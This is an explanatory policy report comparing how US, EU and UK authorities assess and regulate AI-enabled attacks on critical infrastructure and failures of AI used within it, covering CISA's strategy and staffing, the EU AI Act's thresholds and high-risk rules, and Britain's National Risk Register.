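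Both kinds of AI threat appear in CISA's strategy. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026) reports that the agency plans to lead national work on securing new technologies, including superintelligence (the administration's term for AI). MeriTalk reports that CISA wants to quickly deploy technologies that improve cyber defence while dealing with the risks they introduce, which is an integration problem. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reports that the strategy also covers AI-enabled attacks.

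However, AI does not seem to have determined the strategy's priorities. *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review*, The Vanguard USA's digest of other outlets' coverage, reports Utility Dive's judgement that AI and other emerging technologies receive "scant attention". CISA intends to choose what to protect mainly by how much damage losing it would do.

Ranking infrastructure by the consequences of an attack is a reasonable way to decide which utility to help first, but it is less useful for deciding what to help with. In the invented example, a successful attack costs $50 million in every row, while the expected loss ranges from $5 million to $35 million, so an official who looked only at consequences could not tell those situations apart.

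CISA also plans to help the White House develop a National Risk Register, which would identify and quantify risks to infrastructure. The register could be a good place to combine the two kinds of AI threat. An entry for the loss of a city's water supply could include the chance of an AI-assisted attack, the chance that the utility's own AI fails, and how much each affects the other. Officials would first have to estimate those likelihoods.

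As part of its internal work on priorities, CISA gave its staff guidance in November on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*).

Andersen has divided AI security into three areas: securing AI models, using AI in cyber defence, and making sure organisations understand the governance and data risks of AI. ExecutiveGov, citing MeriTalk, quotes him as saying CISA will "have a foot in every single one of those broad buckets".

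Andersen's areas don't follow the split between capability and integration. Governance and data risks arise mostly when organisations install AI. Securing models can mean protecting a utility's forecasting model or preventing the theft of a frontier model from its developer. Using AI in defence means responding to attackers by installing more AI. Attacks that use AI have no area of their own, although he has separately warned that AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster.

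A promise to be active in all three areas also leaves unclear which would come first if CISA could pursue only one. Andersen has been clearer about priorities elsewhere. Security Boulevard's *revisiting cisa priorities for fy2026 and beyond* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he summed up CISA's task as deterring "the threat of China 2027". By June 2026 he was calling for "ruthless prioritization" of cyber-physical risks, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). The first priority is an adversary and the second is a type of damage, and either could involve both kinds of AI threat.

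Some decisions have a documented link to one kind of threat. AI-enhanced attacks partly influenced CISA's June directive on repairing software flaws. According to SC Media's *CISA to reevaluate risk prioritization for critical infrastructure and federal agencies*, the directive would have agencies consider whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate its use and whether they are already exploiting it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget also cited attackers' use of AI when it changed the rules on which records of network activity agencies must keep.

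On threats from AI inside critical infrastructure, Robb (2026), in *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*, attributes the guidance on AI in operational technology to a growing gap between the spread of AI in essential services and efforts to secure it. Each kind of threat has therefore prompted some action, but none of these accounts describes officials comparing the two and choosing between them.

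AI may also begin to affect the priorities. According to S&P Global, the administration announced on 14 July 2026 that the clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle, would use frontier models such as Mythos to give defenders prioritised information about threats and repairs. This could help a small utility with time to fix only ten of its 200 flaws. But if the model ranked a dangerous flaw 50th, many utilities could leave it unfixed at the same time.

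### Staff and money

CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*, so it has far fewer people for this work. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, a review of that year based on interviews, reports that the agency also closed whole divisions and that some organisations that used to ask it for help had turned to consultants or industry alliances.

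The agency has since tried to rebuild. In June 2026 Andersen described plans to hire 329 people, and later that month Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers that CISA would recruit about 600 over the next year. By September at least 250 candidates had tentative offers but no start dates. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns about the agency's ability* reports that nearly 1,000 employees left in the first half of 2025 alone, so even 600 recruits would replace only about three-fifths of them.

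While CISA was hiring, the administration was asking Congress to shrink it. The 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. Some of those positions may already be empty, because CISA had only 2,389 employees in January 2026, fewer than the administration had requested. MeriTalk puts the budget reduction at $386 million, while *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) puts it at $700 million. Congress makes the final decision, and members of both parties objected to the cuts proposed for the previous year.

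CISA's stated priorities conflict most clearly with its resources in the area of partnerships. The agency relies on industry in every part of its 2030 strategy, yet the budget request would remove 120 of the 145 positions in the programme that manages voluntary partnerships. CISA says it would concentrate on its work as a sector agency and as national coordinator. That may preserve some of the most important contacts, but coordination also requires staff who know the companies.

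These cuts could weaken work on both kinds of threat. An agency with fewer contacts at utilities will find it harder to warn them about attackers and to learn which AI tools they have installed. The published figures do not break down CISA's staff or spending by type of threat, so they cannot show whether the agency has shifted staff or money from one to the other.

In August 2026 five Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to investigate which CISA programmes the cuts had affected, and whether the agency uses workforce data to match its staff to its priorities. CISA must begin its own review by 25 December 2026, and a plan for carrying out the strategy and measuring the results is due about four months later. The strategy does not identify which services will receive less, so operators do not yet know what help they can rely on.

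## How the EU, the UK and other allies divide the subject

The European Union (EU)'s AI Act treats the two kinds of threat separately, with one set of rules for companies that develop very capable general-purpose models and another for AI that helps keep infrastructure safe. The UK has no comparable law. Its government publishes a register of national risks and deals with AI mainly in a separate analysis of long-term problems.

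### EU rules for the most capable models

The Act's stricter rules for developers apply when a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, gives two ways for a model to qualify. Benchmarks and other technical tools can show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

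The Act also presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, adds that companies plan their use of computing power well in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

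President Biden's reporting threshold was ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* estimates that the computing used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow from the lower threshold to the higher one in 10 to 13 months. A fixed threshold would soon cover many ordinary models, and the Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when necessary. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls computing only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

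Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The rules deal mainly with capability threats, because they apply wherever people use the model. If a model could help criminals stop pumps across Europe, its developer would have to address that danger even if no waterworks used AI. But criminals could use a smaller model below the threshold, whose developer would have none of these extra duties unless the model qualified in another way.

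### EU rules for AI that keeps infrastructure safe

The Act's rules for infrastructure depend on what an AI system is for. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a system is high-risk if its supplier intends it as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These areas cover only part of the American list of 16 sectors, which also includes chemicals and food. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to use training data that meets quality standards, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system, among other duties.

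In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new definition, which covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

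The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, gives examples of systems in each category. It refers readers to draft guidelines for the general conditions, so some of its answers could change.

| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Measures pressure in a water system | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of drinking water |
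| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It protects the infrastructure |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | No | It has no direct link to the potential harm |
| Warns a control room of a possible outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Monitors a grid's communications for intruders | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

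The demand-forecasting tool that left a grid 700 megawatts short in an earlier example would therefore probably not be high-risk. The Commission reasons that the grid's core safety functions do not depend on such a tool. In the example, those functions could have worked perfectly and saved the grid by cutting power to 350,000 homes at −15°C.

The grid operator's customers might reasonably call that a danger to health. The amended definition partly supports them, since it covers AI whose failure would endanger people. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* also cites disruption to social and economic life as a reason for regulating infrastructure AI. But the Commission does not consider the forecasting tool high-risk, though it accepts that a bad forecast of grid imbalances could affect the electricity supply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical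 Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's guide to the draft guidelines, calls the category a "narrow gateway".

The reason for excluding outage warnings is also open to question. The Commission points out that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. But a missed warning could have serious consequences if staff had come to rely on the tool and stopped looking for faults themselves.

### What follows when one set of rules starts first

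The duties for high-risk infrastructure AI were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Commission's powers over model developers. The Digital Omnibus postponed the infrastructure duties by 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

The EU explained that both the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. A supplier of water sensors would struggle to prove its product was accurate enough if nobody had agreed how to measure accuracy.

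A water company could install an AI pressure sensor in spring 2027, before these duties apply. If the sensor used a small, specialised model, the rules for general-purpose models would not cover it either. A control room that used a frontier model would be somewhat better protected, because the developer already has to test the model. However, those tests address risks across the EU and might never include the switches on one particular grid.

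The delay could also mean that by late 2027 EU officials know much more about what models can do than about how infrastructure AI fails. Model developers already have to test their models and report serious incidents, but the documentation duties for infrastructure AI do not yet apply. American officials have the same gap in their evidence, although they rely mostly on voluntary arrangements.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with the models. Only a few companies develop the most capable ones, and a safeguard in one model can protect people in many countries. The infrastructure rules will affect far more suppliers, many of them small. Delaying those rules also makes no difference to demand forecasters if the Commission keeps excluding them.

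The Act connects the two sets of rules when a company builds a high-risk system on another company's model. The two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the builder needs to comply. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must also tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, unless the supplier clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand.

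A grid operator that wanted an existing AI assistant to recommend shutdowns could therefore learn where the assistant tends to go wrong, provided the supplier had not ruled out that use. This would help in assessing a case that belongs to both kinds of threat.

Officials can use the Act's classifications to decide which companies have which duties, but the classifications are not threat assessments and cannot be used to estimate how much harm to expect. A traffic-light controller is high-risk because of its function, and one that fails ten times as often falls into the same class. The computing threshold likewise gives no information about who might misuse a model.

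National governments assess risks to infrastructure under a separate EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which also supplies the AI Act's definition of critical infrastructure. RTR, Austria's communications regulator, draws the two laws as overlapping circles, with each covering some things that the other does not. An assessment under the directive therefore may not cover every system the AI Act regulates.

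### The UK's risk register

The British government comes closer to measuring risk. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It contains 95 entries, including floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. Officials describe a plausible worst case for each risk and use common scales for likelihood and impact.

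The likelihood scale has five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and the impact scale runs from minor to catastrophic. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) reports that officials raised the impact of losing drinking water to catastrophic after further analysis. They put its likelihood at between 5% and 25%, the same band as a future pandemic.

Officials assess the likelihood of accidents over five years but of attacks over only two, so the scores are not directly comparable. If the chance stays the same every year, the 5% to 25% band means about 1% to 5.6% a year for an accident and about 2.5% to 13.4% a year for an attack. An attack on a waterworks could therefore have the same likelihood score as an accidental failure even though the attack was more than twice as likely in any given year.

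The government uses the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats can change much faster. A similar argument is made for assessing capability threats more often. But a failure caused by an operator's AI would normally count as an accident, so officials would consider it over five years, even though the supplier might replace the model several times in that period.

AI has no likelihood or impact score of its own in the UK's risk register. The government calls it a chronic risk, a continuing problem that gradually does harm, and scores only sudden emergencies there. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers AI along with problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government considers probability less useful for such problems, so it describes possible futures instead.

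Its AI chapter concentrates on frontier models, although the title, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", suggests that it covers both kinds of threat. "Use" mostly means the effects of AI on jobs, fairness and privacy. The chapter warns that attackers can poison training data but doesn't discuss the AI in waterworks or power grids. It links AI to only two emergencies, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both links concern capability threats.

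Officials can fill this gap whenever they update the register, because the department responsible for each emergency must then provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. The 2026 edition added a cyberattack on water infrastructure, so the department responsible should consider attackers who use AI. Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the global IT outage of July 2024 and could include the failure of an AI service that many operators share.

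This is the kind of combined assessment the American sector reports lacked, but the published scores do not show how much AI contributed. The likelihood bands are also so wide that the score would stay the same if AI raised the chance of a successful attack from 6% to 24%.

### Who combines the evidence in Britain

In the UK, AISI tests frontier models, NCSC advises infrastructure operators, and government departments are responsible for risks in their own sectors. A government minister told Parliament that AISI had worked with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic before it released Mythos.

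The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belongs to, says in its *Letter AI Security Institute* that AISI draws on NCSC's expertise and works with defence scientists to assess what advanced AI could do. A test result can therefore reach the people who advise utilities, but someone still has to turn it into an estimate of likelihood before it can change a score in the register.

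Two parts of government could each be said to combine the evidence. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), the department's COBR Directorate leads the overall system for preparing for emergencies. Independent experts also review the departments' estimates. DSIT has its own AI risk register. DSIT (2024) said a specialist team maintained it with help from other departments.

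DSIT's register may be the better place to compare the two kinds of AI threat, because its scope is broader. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that DSIT's register already did and covered "the full spectrum of AI risks". DSIT had promised in 2024 to begin publishing its register that spring, but Jarvis did not refer the MP to a published version.

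The NCSC has also considered both kinds of threat together, at least for cyberattacks. *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* (Say, 2025) reports that the NCSC's assessment of the period to 2027 covered both attackers with better tools and infrastructure whose own AI gave attackers more ways in. The NCSC also predicted a growing divide between organisations that could keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that could not.

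An organisation on the wrong side of that divide could face more attackers while also running AI that it can't protect. The combined risk can then be greater than the sum of two separate estimates, as the invented utility example showed.

Computer Weekly reports that NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, or about 40 a month. NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on infrastructure over the past year. An assessor could start from these figures to estimate likelihood, but would still need to know how many of the attacks AI made possible and how many did serious damage.

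### Joint work by other allies

Canada, Australia and New Zealand have joined the US and the UK in publishing on both kinds of threat, but in separate documents. The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology was for operators who install AI, while the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 was about attackers with more capable models. Neither contains scores that would let a government compare the two threats.

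Some allies publish broader assessments that could eventually include such scores. The *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) from Ireland's NCSC has annexes on its method, results and sector risks. The minister's foreword mentions new technologies and supply chain weaknesses among the influences on infrastructure risk. AI could affect the likelihood of several risks in such an assessment without having its own entry.

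### What each approach offers

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More capable AI** | Intelligence agencies assess attackers, and the NSA leads decisions on which models are covered | The Commission's AI Office oversees model developers | AISI tests models |
| **AI inside infrastructure** | Sector agencies assess risks, with CISA coordinating | National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules | Government departments assess risks, and NCSC advises operators |
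| **Combining the two** | CISA coordinates infrastructure risk, but the 2024 AI assessments gave no level of risk | The AI Act connects some duties but does not produce a combined estimate | Departments must show how AI worsens emergencies, and DSIT has an AI risk register |
| **Published likelihood and impact** | No level of risk in any of the 17 sector AI assessments | None in the Act's classifications | Yes for emergencies, but not for AI by itself |

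The United States has gone furthest in examining AI sector by sector, with 17 assessments. The British chapter on AI is much less specific about infrastructure. An EU official could classify a system correctly without learning how common it is in the water sector.

American readers can also see from GAO's audit what those assessments lack, but a minister's description of DSIT's register doesn't let outsiders check it in the same way.

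The EU's advantage is that its rules are binding. Developers of the most capable models already have legal duties there, and companies selling high-risk infrastructure AI will have them from December 2027. In the US, a power company can ignore the voluntary guidance on AI, and a frontier developer can decline the 30-day government review. But the EU's high-risk rules apply to a fairly narrow group of infrastructure tools, so American guidance covers some dangers that they leave out.

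Britain has the more useful method for setting priorities, because it rates accidents and attacks on the same scales and makes a department responsible for each. A British official can compare a cyberattack on the water supply with an accidental failure after allowing for the different time periods, while an American official would first have to estimate the likelihoods. Britain also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, whereas CISA intends to give less priority to all-hazards planning.
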